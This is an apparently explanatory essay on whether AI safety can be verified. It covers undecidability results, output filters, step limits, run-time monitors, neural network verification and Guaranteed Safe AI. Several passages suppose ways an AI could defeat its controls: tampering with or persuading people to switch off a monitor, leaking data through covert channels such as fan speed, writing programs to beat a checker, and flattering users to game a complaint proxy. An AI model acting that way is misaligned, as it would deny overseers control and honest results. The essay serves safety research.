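No method can judge every program correctly, but people who rely on software seldom need one. They can accept only programs that come with a proof, build only systems of a kind that some method can always judge, or let a program run and stop it just before it does something forbidden. Each approach has a drawback, and computer security researchers have experience with all three, because in the 1970s and 1980s they met impossibility proofs like those now applied to AI.

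### Access rights and viruses

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer that many people share as a table, with a row for each user or running program and a column for each thing they might use, such as a file. Each cell lists rights, such as reading or writing. A fixed set of commands changes the table. For example, Sam can create a file called Data, which makes him its owner, and can then give Joe the right to read it. The system is safe if no sequence of commands could pass a certain right to someone unreliable.

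Each command checks whether certain rights are present and then makes a short list of changes, without loops. Even so, Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every such system. A series of commands can imitate a Turing machine, with rights in the table representing symbols on the tape, so that somebody gains the forbidden right exactly when the machine halts.

Harrison and colleagues compared the problem to deciding whether a grammar is ambiguous, which is also undecidable in general, and did not conclude that secure operating systems were impossible. Most programming languages have grammars that pass a standard test guaranteeing they are unambiguous. Harrison and colleagues looked for a similar test for access rights, but found one only for systems whose commands each make a single change, which they called "not terribly realistic". In such a system, no command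 can both create a file and make someone its owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof of how hard these systems are to check.

Other researchers made more progress by changing the system. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder in the same year presented a system whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Minsky and then Sandhu explored the boundary between decidable and undecidable systems. Forbidding commands that take rights away is not enough to make safety decidable, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

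A shorter proof concerns computer viruses, which are programs that infect other programs with copies of themselves. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposed that a procedure D could identify every virus correctly. A program could then run D on itself and infect other programs exactly when D classified it as not a virus, so D would be wrong. This is the program d that defeats any sound and complete checker, with infection as the forbidden act. Cohen was interested in detection because he thought preventing viruses might be infeasible if people wanted to share programs widely.

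The antivirus industry settled for detectors that make mistakes. A typical scanner searches files for patterns found in known viruses. Whether a file contains a given pattern is decidable, but scanners miss new viruses that lack the known patterns and flag harmless files that contain them. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, argues that impossible does not mean hopeless, and that people have to redefine such problems and look for solutions that work well in practice. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur take a similar view in a review of undecidable problems in malware analysis, such as detecting harmful behaviour that waits for a trigger.

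Tolerating a detector's mistakes works for viruses partly because people can usually clean an infected computer or restore it from a backup. That approach is a poor model for an AI that might do irreversible harm the first time a detector missed something. Jones, Lipton and Snyder set a more promising precedent by building systems that can be checked.

### Programs that come with a proof

Many programmers use a sound checker every day. In a language with a static type system, every piece of data has a type, such as number or text, and a type checker rejects any program that might apply an operation to the wrong type. For example, a program might run an arbitrary Turing machine T and then try to divide a word by three. If T never halts, the program is safe because it never reaches the division, but the type checker rejects it anyway, without checking whether T halts. The programmer cannot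 use this safe program, but can get a very similar one accepted by deleting the faulty line.

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s, extends this approach to other requirements. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the recipient's policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof always finishes, so a policy that is undecidable for programs alone may be decidable for programs paired with proofs, as Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider point out in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006). The recipient also has less software to trust, because a program that checks proofs is thought to be easier to write correctly than one that finds them.

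The drawback is that the recipient must reject every safe program that arrives without a proof. Nobody can supply one for the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture until somebody proves the conjecture. Whichever formal system the recipient uses, some safe programs have no proof in it. For ordinary software, the main obstacle is the labour of writing proofs, and compilers can do much of it. Hamlen and colleagues describe compilers that produce a program and its proof together. If the original program might break the policy, such a compiler can reject it or insert checks that change its behaviour whenever it is about to break the policy.

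A proof also protects the recipient only against what the policy forbids. For example, proving that a program never accesses another program's memory doesn't show that the emails it sends are safe.

### Building AI from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and two other computer scientists in Brazil propose restricting the design of AI systems instead of trying to judge arbitrary ones. They present the argument in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and expand it in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume that people have already expressed what they want as a judge function J, where J(i, o) is true if output o is an acceptable response to input i. They call an AI aligned if J is true for its output on every input.

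Melo and colleagues first prove that no verifier can decide this for every AI. Like the program d, the AI in their proof runs the verifier on its own code and then behaves in a way that makes the verdict wrong. They also give a reduction from the halting problem. They acknowledge that the formal proof amounts to Rice's theorem and that their article "rephrases established theorems in the light of AI".

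The proof concerns arbitrary AIs, so one proposal is to build AIs from a finite set of parts that provably have the desired property, combining them only with operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

Building a system from programs that each have a proven property works well when the property is that a program always finishes. A layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, so it finishes, and so does a network with finitely many layers. Alignment is harder to preserve. A program that looks up someone's address and a program that posts text on a public website may each be acceptable alone, but together they could publish the address. A designer would need to combine programs in ways that provably prevent this. The general method Melo and colleagues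 offer is to filter the output.

### A filter that substitutes an approved answer

The filter works as follows:

1. The AI receives an input i and computes an output o.
2. The judge function examines both.
3. If J accepts o, the filter releases it. Otherwise the filter releases a substitute that J does accept for that input.

The combined system is aligned by construction, regardless of how the AI works internally. For example, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might return 1.3. A filter can replace any number above 1 with 1 and any number below 0 with 0. The output is then a valid probability, but the network may still be wrong about the cat. This construction takes extra computing time and makes some answers less useful. It can also guarantee misalignment if someone installs a judge that accepts only bad outputs.

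The guarantee depends on several assumptions about J. A program that always finishes must be able to compute J. J must accept at least one output for every input, which may be impossible if a car is about to crash and every option will hurt someone. Harm must also be detectable from one input and one output, perhaps with some context, but an agent could give a series of answers that are each acceptable and add up to something harmful. Finally, J must accept only what people would really want it to accept. Melo and colleagues call defining J the main practical difficulty, and defining harm is hard even without an AI.

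The first assumption is harder to meet than it looks when the output is a program. Suppose a user asks for code and the AI writes a copy of HaltHarm, the program that runs a Turing machine T and then harms people, with a particular T filled in. J has to accept or reject this code, but the proof about the harming problem shows that no J that always finishes can accept all harmless programs and reject all harmful ones. A safe J would have to reject some harmless code, so the filter has the same drawback as proof-carrying code.

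Existing filters fall well short of this ideal. Melo and colleagues mention Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block potentially harmful outputs from language models. Like the judge function, these classifiers check each output, but they learned what to block from training data, so nobody can prove they will judge unfamiliar cases correctly.

Melo and colleagues apply the filter only to AIs that always finish, because J cannot evaluate an output that never arrives. But a filter that withholds every output until J accepts it is safe even when the AI runs forever, provided that the AI can safely output nothing. That is true of a chatbot, but not of the program that controls a car's brakes.

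### Limits on how long an AI can run

A language model writes text one small piece at a time and stops when it produces an end marker. It isn't guaranteed to produce one, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of pieces. An agent runs the model in a loop of acting and checking the results, which could also go on forever. Some reasoning models are designed to run for longer. Melo and colleagues cite s1, whose developers made it continue thinking by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop.

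Their remedy is a counter that covers the whole system and ends the run after a set number of steps. Alternatively, a parameter in the model could gradually force it into a final state that no input can make it leave. They suggest limits of around 2⁸⁰ steps, and about 32 final states, which is few enough for specialists to examine each one.

Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is true if the limit on steps is fixed in advance. A program that stops within 100 steps can read at most 100 symbols of input, so one could in principle try every input of that length. If HaltHarm is limited to N steps, we can also find out whether it will do harm by running T for up to N steps. If T has not halted by then, the limit stops HaltHarm before it does any harm.

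If a program always finishes, we can find its output on any one input by running it, but no algorithm can decide for every such program whether all its outputs are acceptable. For example, a program might run another program T for as many steps as its input has symbols, and give an unacceptable output only if T has halted by then. All its outputs are acceptable only if T never halts, so an algorithm that could check every such program would solve the halting problem. A fixed limit on running time removes this undecidability, but a guarantee that every run will eventually finish does not.

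Gumbau Mezquita objects that the proposal only moves the difficulty, because a self-modifying AI might turn into any of infinitely many finite systems, and no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. But if a counter outside the AI's control imposes the same limit on every version, only finitely many behaviours are possible. His other objection, that checking even one finite system may take far too long, is harder to answer.

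A step limit also has practical drawbacks. It cuts off useful tasks that take a long time, and it doesn't prevent harm before the limit. HaltHarm, for example, does harm almost at once if T is short. The limit also doesn't necessarily stop anything the AI has already started, such as a program running on another computer. Melo and colleagues stress that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned.

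They also propose giving the AI a reason to stop. Its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, would be

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with running time t. After some point the penalty must exceed every possible reward. They suggest the form C(t) = αe^(βt). If the largest reward is 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1 per minute, the penalty overtakes it after about 46 minutes. They illustrate the idea with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom floods the house because he doesn't know how to stop it fetching water.

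Melo and colleagues call this a mathematical guarantee of halting, which is too strong. It works only if the AI really maximises U, and they themselves prove that it is impossible to check, for an arbitrary AI, whether it does what its designers specified. An external counter is more reliable because it ends the run whatever the AI is trying to achieve.

### Stopping the forbidden step

A counter stops every run at the same point, whether or not anything is wrong, while a run-time monitor checks what the program is about to do. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it has access only to the steps of the current run and can end that run before the next step. Firewalls and many operating system protections work this way.

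One of his example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file, which might prevent it from leaking the contents. The monitor for this policy has two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows every step. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to "file read", where it allows every step except sending a message. If the program tries to send one, the monitor ends the run.

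HaltHarm needs an even simpler monitor, with a single state that allows every step except HarmHumans().

- If T never halts, HaltHarm never gets past its first line. The monitor never intervenes, and nobody comes to harm.
- If T halts, HaltHarm reaches HarmHumans(), and the monitor ends the run before carrying it out.

The monitor only has to inspect the next operation to see whether it is HarmHumans(), so nobody has to find out in advance which of these outcomes will happen. The program d cannot defeat the monitor, because the monitor makes no prediction for d to contradict. Even if d contains a complete copy of the monitor, the real one still ends the run when d's next operation is HarmHumans().

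If HarmHumans() is the only way to do harm, the monitor achieves the purpose of strict containment, because it leaves harmless runs unchanged and stops harmful ones in time. It does this without sorting the runs in advance, which Alfonseca and colleagues proved impossible.

Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Whether a run breaks the policy must depend on that run alone, and the violation must occur at a definite step that nothing later can undo. A monitor cannot ensure that something good eventually happens. For example, it can prevent an online seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the goods, but it cannot make the delivery if the seller simply stops.

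### Checking, monitoring and rewriting

Hamlen and colleagues compared monitoring with two other methods, static checking and rewriting. Static checking accepts or rejects a program before it runs. Rewriting changes a program before it runs, so that the new version always obeys the policy. If the original already obeyed the policy, the new version must behave equivalently.

| Method | Policies it can enforce on every program | Example |
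|---|---|---|
| Static checking | Exactly the decidable ones | The program stops within 100 steps |
| Monitoring | Only policies whose violations a search would eventually find, and not all of those | The program never writes to the part of the disk that starts the computer |
| Rewriting | A collection that need not match any level of the arithmetical hierarchy | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

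The disk policy is undecidable, because a program might run an arbitrary Turing machine before writing to the disk. A static checker can enforce it only by also rejecting some programs that would have obeyed it. A monitor can instead wait until the program is about to write. However, monitoring usually slows programs down. It may also stop a program halfway through a long task, leaving someone to undo the finished part, whereas a static checker finds the problem before the program runs.

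Rewriting HaltHarm is easy, since we can replace HarmHumans() with an instruction to stop. Rewriting can also enforce policies that monitoring cannot, such as the rule that a program must not react to the secret file. To detect a violation, a monitor would have to compare what the program does with what it would have done without the file, and this comparison may never finish. A rewriter can change the program so that every list of files it receives leaves out the secret one. It doesn't have to work out which programs would have broken the policy, because programs that would have ignored the file behave as before and the others can no longer react to it.

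### Harm that a monitor misses

The monitor for HaltHarm works because harm has a name and a single place in the program, which is seldom true of real harm. Even enforcing the rule against sending messages after reading a file requires identifying every way to send one, and Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A program might, for instance, communicate by varying the speed of the computer's fan. When an AI advises people, a monitor may have only ordinary sentences to check, and whether they do harm depends on who reads them.

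A single run is also not enough to check whether a program obeys some policies. Suppose a program holds a secret and sends the message "hello". We cannot tell whether this reveals anything about the secret without knowing what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. Schneider notes that monitors can prevent such leaks only by enforcing a stricter policy, such as forbidding all messages after the program has read the secret, but a stricter policy also blocks harmless behaviour.

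A monitor can also detect a violation too late to prevent it. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. If the first program then uses the resource again, the monitor can detect the violation, but two programs are already using the resource at once. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, when the first program signals, whether that program will ever use the resource again, which is as hard as the halting problem. The same difficulty arises whenever an AI takes an irreversible step that is harmful only because of what follows.

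Some events are beyond a monitor's control. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule, because stopping the program does not stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, extended the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and determined exactly which policies remain enforceable. Stopping a program can also be dangerous, for instance when it is flying an aircraft. A monitor for such a program needs a safe action to fall back on, just as the output filter needs an approved answer.

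A monitor is useless if the program can tamper with it. Schneider requires that the monitor receive a correct and complete record of the program's steps, that the program be unable to alter the monitor's state, and that the monitor have enough control to end the run. Rewriting a program to include its own monitor doesn't avoid these requirements, and people must also trust the rewriting tool. A superintelligence might look for flaws in the hardware or persuade someone to switch the monitor off. But a monitor can be much simpler than the AI it watches and need not change while in use, so designers may be able to prove that it works as specified even if they can prove very little about the AI.

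## Finite machines and the cost of checking them

The undecidability proofs are about machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with finite memory has finitely many possible states, so in principle an algorithm can answer any yes-or-no question about its behaviour. But this helps very little in practice, because the algorithm would take far too long.

### Counting states

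Melo and colleagues note that a computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states. If it receives no outside input and is still running after 2^M steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will never halt.

One gigabyte of memory holds 8 billion bits, so it has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. A computer that had carried out 10¹⁸ steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵ steps, enough to go through all the states of a 118-bit memory, which is less than 15 bytes.

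The main obstacle to checking whether a finite computer halts is time. The checker needs only about twice the computer's memory, because it has to store a copy of that memory and a counter of about the same size. Melo and colleagues, by contrast, say that checking a computer would take a much bigger one, which would itself need a still bigger one to check it.

Testing every input is just as hopeless. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

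### Proof without enumeration

One short proof shows that a + b equals b + a for all 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, so nobody has to check each pair. Similar reasoning can work for neural networks.

Many networks consist of units called ReLUs. Each ReLU adds up its inputs, multiplied by fixed weights, and passes on the total if it is positive or 0 if it is not. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two small examples with three ReLUs each. The first computes the larger of two numbers, which a line of algebra proves for all the infinitely many possible inputs. The second has less tidy weights:

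N(x, y) = 0.07 + 0.24·max(0, 0.33x + 0.2y) + 0.84·max(0, 1.13y − 0.1x) + 0.97·max(0, 1.03x − 1.03y)

Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this network computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it seems to give roughly the larger number. Suppose a specification requires the output to be within 0.1 of the larger number whenever both inputs are between 0 and 10. We can check this by considering which units are active, meaning that they pass on a positive number:

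- If y is at least as large as x, the third unit passes on 0, and the error is never more than 0.07.
- If x is larger and the second and third units are both active, the error is again never more than 0.07.
- If y is less than about 0.09 times x, the second unit passes on 0. The error then reaches 0.853 when x is 10 and y is 0, where the network returns 10.853.

Within each case the output is linear, so the error is largest at a corner of the region and we only need to calculate it at the corners. The network passed both tests but fails the specification. The same calculations prove that its error never exceeds 0.86 on this range.

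A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, so verification tools try to avoid checking each one separately. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains the usual approach, which is to calculate bounds on each layer's output. Suppose that a and b each lie between −1 and 1, and that a network computes a + b and a − b, then adds the results. The simplest method bounds each result separately, between −2 and 2, which puts their sum between −4 and 4. A better method tracks how both results depend on a and b, so it can simplify the sum to 2a, which lies between −2 and 2.

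Both methods can prove that the output stays below 5, but only the second can prove that it stays below 3. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the tool can split the problem in two, for example according to whether a certain unit is active, and calculate tighter limits for each half. A tool that stops splitting early is sound but not complete. Splitting for as long as necessary makes it complete as well, but may take exponentially long.

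### The complexity of checking a network

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount. Confirming that a given input violates the specification is quick, but no known method can quickly find such an input, or rule one out, for every network.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle might require that at least one of the statements a, b and c be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) is 1 when the requirement holds and 0 when it does not. A network can add up such terms for a thousand requirements, with some extra units to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. Its output can reach 1,000 only if all the requirements can hold together. A method that could check any network quickly could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a method that can.

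Large language models are transformers, networks that process a text by letting each position draw on information from others. One pass through a transformer always halts. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders, transformers that read a whole text and give one answer. They asked whether there is any text that a given encoder accepts, where acceptance could stand for any output that a specification forbids.

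Sälzer and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable if texts can be of any length and the transformer calculates with unlimited precision. Their proof uses puzzles in which only certain tiles may sit next to each other, and a solution must lead from a given first tile to a given last one. No algorithm can tell which of these puzzles have a solution. For each puzzle, they construct a transformer that reads a list of tiles and accepts it exactly when it is a solution. The transformer checks any one list in a single pass, but there are infinitely many lists.

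They also studied more restricted cases:

| Precision | Length of text | Is there a text that the transformer accepts? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Any | Undecidable |
| Grows slowly with the length of the text | Any | Undecidable |
| Any | Up to a set limit | Decidable, but NP-complete even when the limit is modest |
| Fixed | Any | Decidable, but exponentially costly in the worst case |

Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the undecidability results also hold for softmax, the method most real transformers use to weigh information from different positions. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved that they do, even for transformers with just two attention layers and no information about word order. Such a transformer can count how often each word occurs and test whether the counts satisfy an equation. For example, it might accept only texts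 in which the square of the number of *cats* is one more than twice the square of the number of *dogs*, such as a text with three *cats* and two *dogs*. No algorithm can decide for every equation of this general type whether it has a solution in whole numbers, so no algorithm can decide for every such transformer whether it accepts at least one text.

Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, which makes the question decidable. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that answering it can still require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, because small transformers can check enormous counters. For each n, the paper constructs a transformer of moderate size that accepts some texts, but none shorter than 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. When n is 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

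The most extreme results depend on texts too long to exist, and real models have a maximum input length. With such a limit, the problem is NP-complete, like the one about ReLU networks, so it is still hard in the worst case.

An input limit helps less with agents, which can save notes to files and read them back later, and so work with far more information than fits in one input. An agent's storage is finite at any moment, but people can add more, so for practical purposes it behaves like a universal machine. Sälzer and colleagues left out models that generate text step by step because earlier work had shown that idealised versions of these models are universal machines too. A proof about a single pass of the model therefore doesn't establish what an agent built on it will do over a long task.

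### The largest networks that tools can handle

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one. Each tool receives a network, a specification and a time limit, and has to prove that the network meets the specification or find a counterexample. A typical specification requires that slight changes to the pixels of one image do not change how the network classifies it.

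The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The organisers included it as a problem to solve, which doesn't show that any tool solved it. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers uses much smaller networks, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers.

*Veriphi* (2026) reports proofs about a 105.8-million-parameter network that plans how to load equipment onto Airbus Beluga cargo aircraft. For four of ten sample problems, the tool proved that the network's answer was robust to changes of up to 5% in the problem's details. It took an average of 2.6 seconds per problem.

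Leading AI companies seldom publish the size of their models now, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and the open model Kimi K2 had about a trillion in 2025, more than 9,000 times the size of the Beluga network. The properties to be proved differ even more than the sizes. Proving that one answer stays the same when one input changes slightly is far easier than proving that a chatbot never helps anyone make a weapon, even if somebody could specify the chatbot property precisely.

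Vorobyov and Ilyushin identify graphics processor memory as the practical bottleneck. By storing a network's weights across two processors instead of one, they reduced peak memory use by 34–39% on some networks without changing the results. Gains of that size will not close a several-thousand-fold gap, but AI may speed up the development of better tools. Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, was largely the work of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which two researchers at Stony Brook University directed for two months.

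### Every finite machine at once

Gumbau Mezquita's objection to Melo and colleagues, that a self-modifying AI could turn into any of infinitely many finite systems, relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence in a standard logical language, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as the cells of a memory and their order.

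The proof uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M as a grid. Each row shows the tape at one moment and follows from the row before by M's rules, and in the last row M has halted.

- If M halts, its run fits on a finite grid, so the sentence is true in some finite structure.
- If M never halts, no finite grid fits the description, so the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure.

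An algorithm that could recognise which sentences are true in every finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem.

This undecidability depends on having no limit on size. If we consider only configurations of up to 10³⁰ bits, there are finitely many, so the question becomes decidable, though answering it by search would be hopelessly slow. That limit is far larger than the memory of any computer people are likely to build soon, and an AI that rewrites itself is still confined to the hardware it can obtain.

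Trakhtenbrot's theorem also rules out only a general method for deciding whether any given specification holds for a design at every finite size. Nobody needs such a method, because a designer is interested in only a few specifications. A designer might well want a guarantee that holds at every size, and can sometimes get one. For example, "Every queue has a last person" is easy to prove for all finite queues, although it is false of an infinite one. Programmers similarly prove that a sorting program works on lists of every length.

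Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking even one finite system can be intractable. His example is chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. He says that finding an efficient supervisor for it would be equivalent to settling a famous open question in complexity theory. But that question is about how the computation required grows with the size of the board, so the theory doesn't establish how hard the problem is on an ordinary chessboard, whose size is fixed. He is right that nobody could search every position, but as with networks, there may be other ways to prove what one needs.

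### Whether learning to be human-like is intractable

Intractability has led to another argument for a ceiling on AI. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that nobody can create human-like AI by learning from data, because the computation required would grow too fast. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out their proof and explains why it fails.

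Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw examples of situations and how people behaved in them. She has to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

Here s is a new situation, B_s is the set of appropriate behaviours in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and ε is a small margin. This asks much less of the program than matching a human would, so a proof that even this is intractable would be impressive. The proof has four steps:

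1. Take a problem that researchers already believe to be intractable. We receive strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. We have to say which.
2. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method of learning. Give it these strings and labels as if they were situations and human behaviour.
3. If the program it finds beats chance on new strings, a good predictor exists. If not, none does.
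4. Ingenia's method has therefore solved the intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

Guerzhoy objects to the second step. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to strings and labels that could come from almost any process. Human behaviour is much more structured than that. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for instance, and a learning method can use such regularities. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn everything that a short, fast program could predict, but researchers have known this in essence since the 1980s.

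If the proof worked, it would also show that nobody can learn to classify the photographs in the well-known ImageNet collection, because the proof uses no facts about human behaviour that would distinguish the two tasks. But a neural network learned to do this in 2012. Guerzhoy adds that the same reasoning would apply to an even simpler task, learning to tell whether an image is brighter than average grey.

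Finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable would not necessarily repair the proof. For example, people can encrypt messages by hand with a secret key. Nobody, human or AI, could learn to predict the results without the key, so failing to predict them would not make an AI less than human. An AI that had the key and the instructions could encrypt the messages itself.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable. In any case, a superintelligence would not have to learn from examples of human behaviour. Programs have become superhuman at chess and Go without such examples, by playing against themselves.

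*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues for a ceiling without relying on intractability. It maintains that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no achievable model can capture. It dismisses rising benchmark scores partly because the answers may have been in the training data. That is a fair criticism of many benchmarks, but it cannot explain the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, since there was no earlier proof to copy. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is much tidier than the open-ended environments they have in mind. Even so, a machine can outperform people at a task without being able to model them, as chess programs do.

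### Evidence about ordinary cases

Van Rooij and colleagues' argument relies on a worst-case result, and the cases that people care about may be easier. Any attempt to infer from NP-completeness that nobody can verify a useful network has the same weakness. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with logic puzzles like those in the proof about ReLU networks. The general problem is NP-complete, but puzzles in which each requirement mentions at most two statements are easy to solve, so one has to look at the particular puzzle to know how hard it is.

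The most useful evidence about verification would be how the time required grows with network size, for the networks people use and the specifications they need. Competition results are an imperfect guide. The vision-transformer benchmark excludes cases that a simple method could easily verify and those in which an attack found a counterexample, so the remaining cases are harder than average. SuperSimple, a 2026 entrant, is a deliberately basic tool that helps show how many problems need a more advanced one. Competition results would be less reassuring about an AI that deliberately wrote programs to defeat its checker.

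It would also help to know whether trained transformers ever contain the huge counters behind the worst results. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode such counters and might therefore be easier to verify. Developers could then build models of that kind.

For learning, the relevant evidence is how performance on problems too new to have been in the training data improves with more data and computing power. If performance levelled off and stayed well below human ability despite large increases in both, that would be evidence of a ceiling, which van Rooij and colleagues' proof does not provide.

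## What stands between present AI systems and a proof of safety

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute their function Harm for every program, but a developer trying to prove a real AI harmless would get stuck much earlier. The developer would first have to define harm, describe the world well enough to tell which actions cause it, and work out what the AI's billions of trained parameters do. These problems would remain even if a program could solve the halting problem.

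### Writing down what counts as harm

Some requirements are easy to state. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. This rule covers only the computer and what people send to it.

Harm to people is much harder to define. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so a formal version of the rule would need a detailed model of the world. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but would then have to extract its beliefs from an opaque network. The word "harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

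One way round this is to use a proxy, something measurable that usually accompanies harm. A company might count complaints, for example, since harmful answers probably attract more of them. But a system minimising complaints could learn to flatter its users, or to give advice whose bad effects take years to appear. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if a capable planner will optimise for it. Otherwise the system could cause harm even with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

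Developers could also try to learn the specification from people's choices, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even unlimited data usually leaves several possibilities open.

### Describing the world

Without a model of the world, a proof can only relate an AI's inputs to its outputs, not show what those outputs would cause. Engineers write such models by hand for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this accurately for human users, economies or ecosystems. Some of the model would have to come from machine learning, and learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations.

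Small errors in the model add up over time. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the AI is safe for n steps according to the model. The probability that it is safe in reality is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000, this guarantees at least a 90% probability of safety after 1,000 steps, but only 37% after 10,000 and less than 1% after 50,000. The real probability may be much higher, since an error in the model need not lead to harm, but the proof does not guarantee that.

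Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's more basic doubt that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems a minor worry for machines operating in ordinary conditions, where existing theories are extremely accurate. The larger difficulty, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, is that even with perfect physics we could not tell whether a molecule is toxic without also knowing facts about human cells.

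### Weights that nobody wrote to a specification

Good programmers usually have an argument for why their code works, and a formal proof can follow that argument. A trained network comes with no such argument, because training adjusts its numbers until its outputs score well, and nobody chooses each number for a reason that a proof could use. Tools that verify networks directly work only on networks much smaller than today's leading models.

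Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose using neural networks to learn but generally not to act. Another AI would extract what the network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that carries its own proof. They argue that networks are valuable because they are easy to train, so conventional code could do the same job just as efficiently after training.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool studied the network and produced Python code for the same algorithm. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for writing and verifying programs, to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

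This was possible because addition has a short, exact description. There may be no short description of how a network recognises sarcasm or diagnoses a rash, and code as long and tangled as the original network would be no easier to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that an AI may need human-level intelligence to convert its own knowledge into code, so the method might come too late. They think it is more promising to use a second AI to study the first.

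### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods, called Guaranteed Safe AI, that can work without anyone understanding the network. Each method has three parts. A *world model* describes what the AI's outputs would cause, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a quantitative bound on how reliably it does. The verifier can also check a single proposed output, and the result doesn't depend on how the AI produced it.

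Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide:

| Part | Weak version | Strong version | Most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | Rules made of parts that people have audited | Everything that people might want, in every context |
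| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

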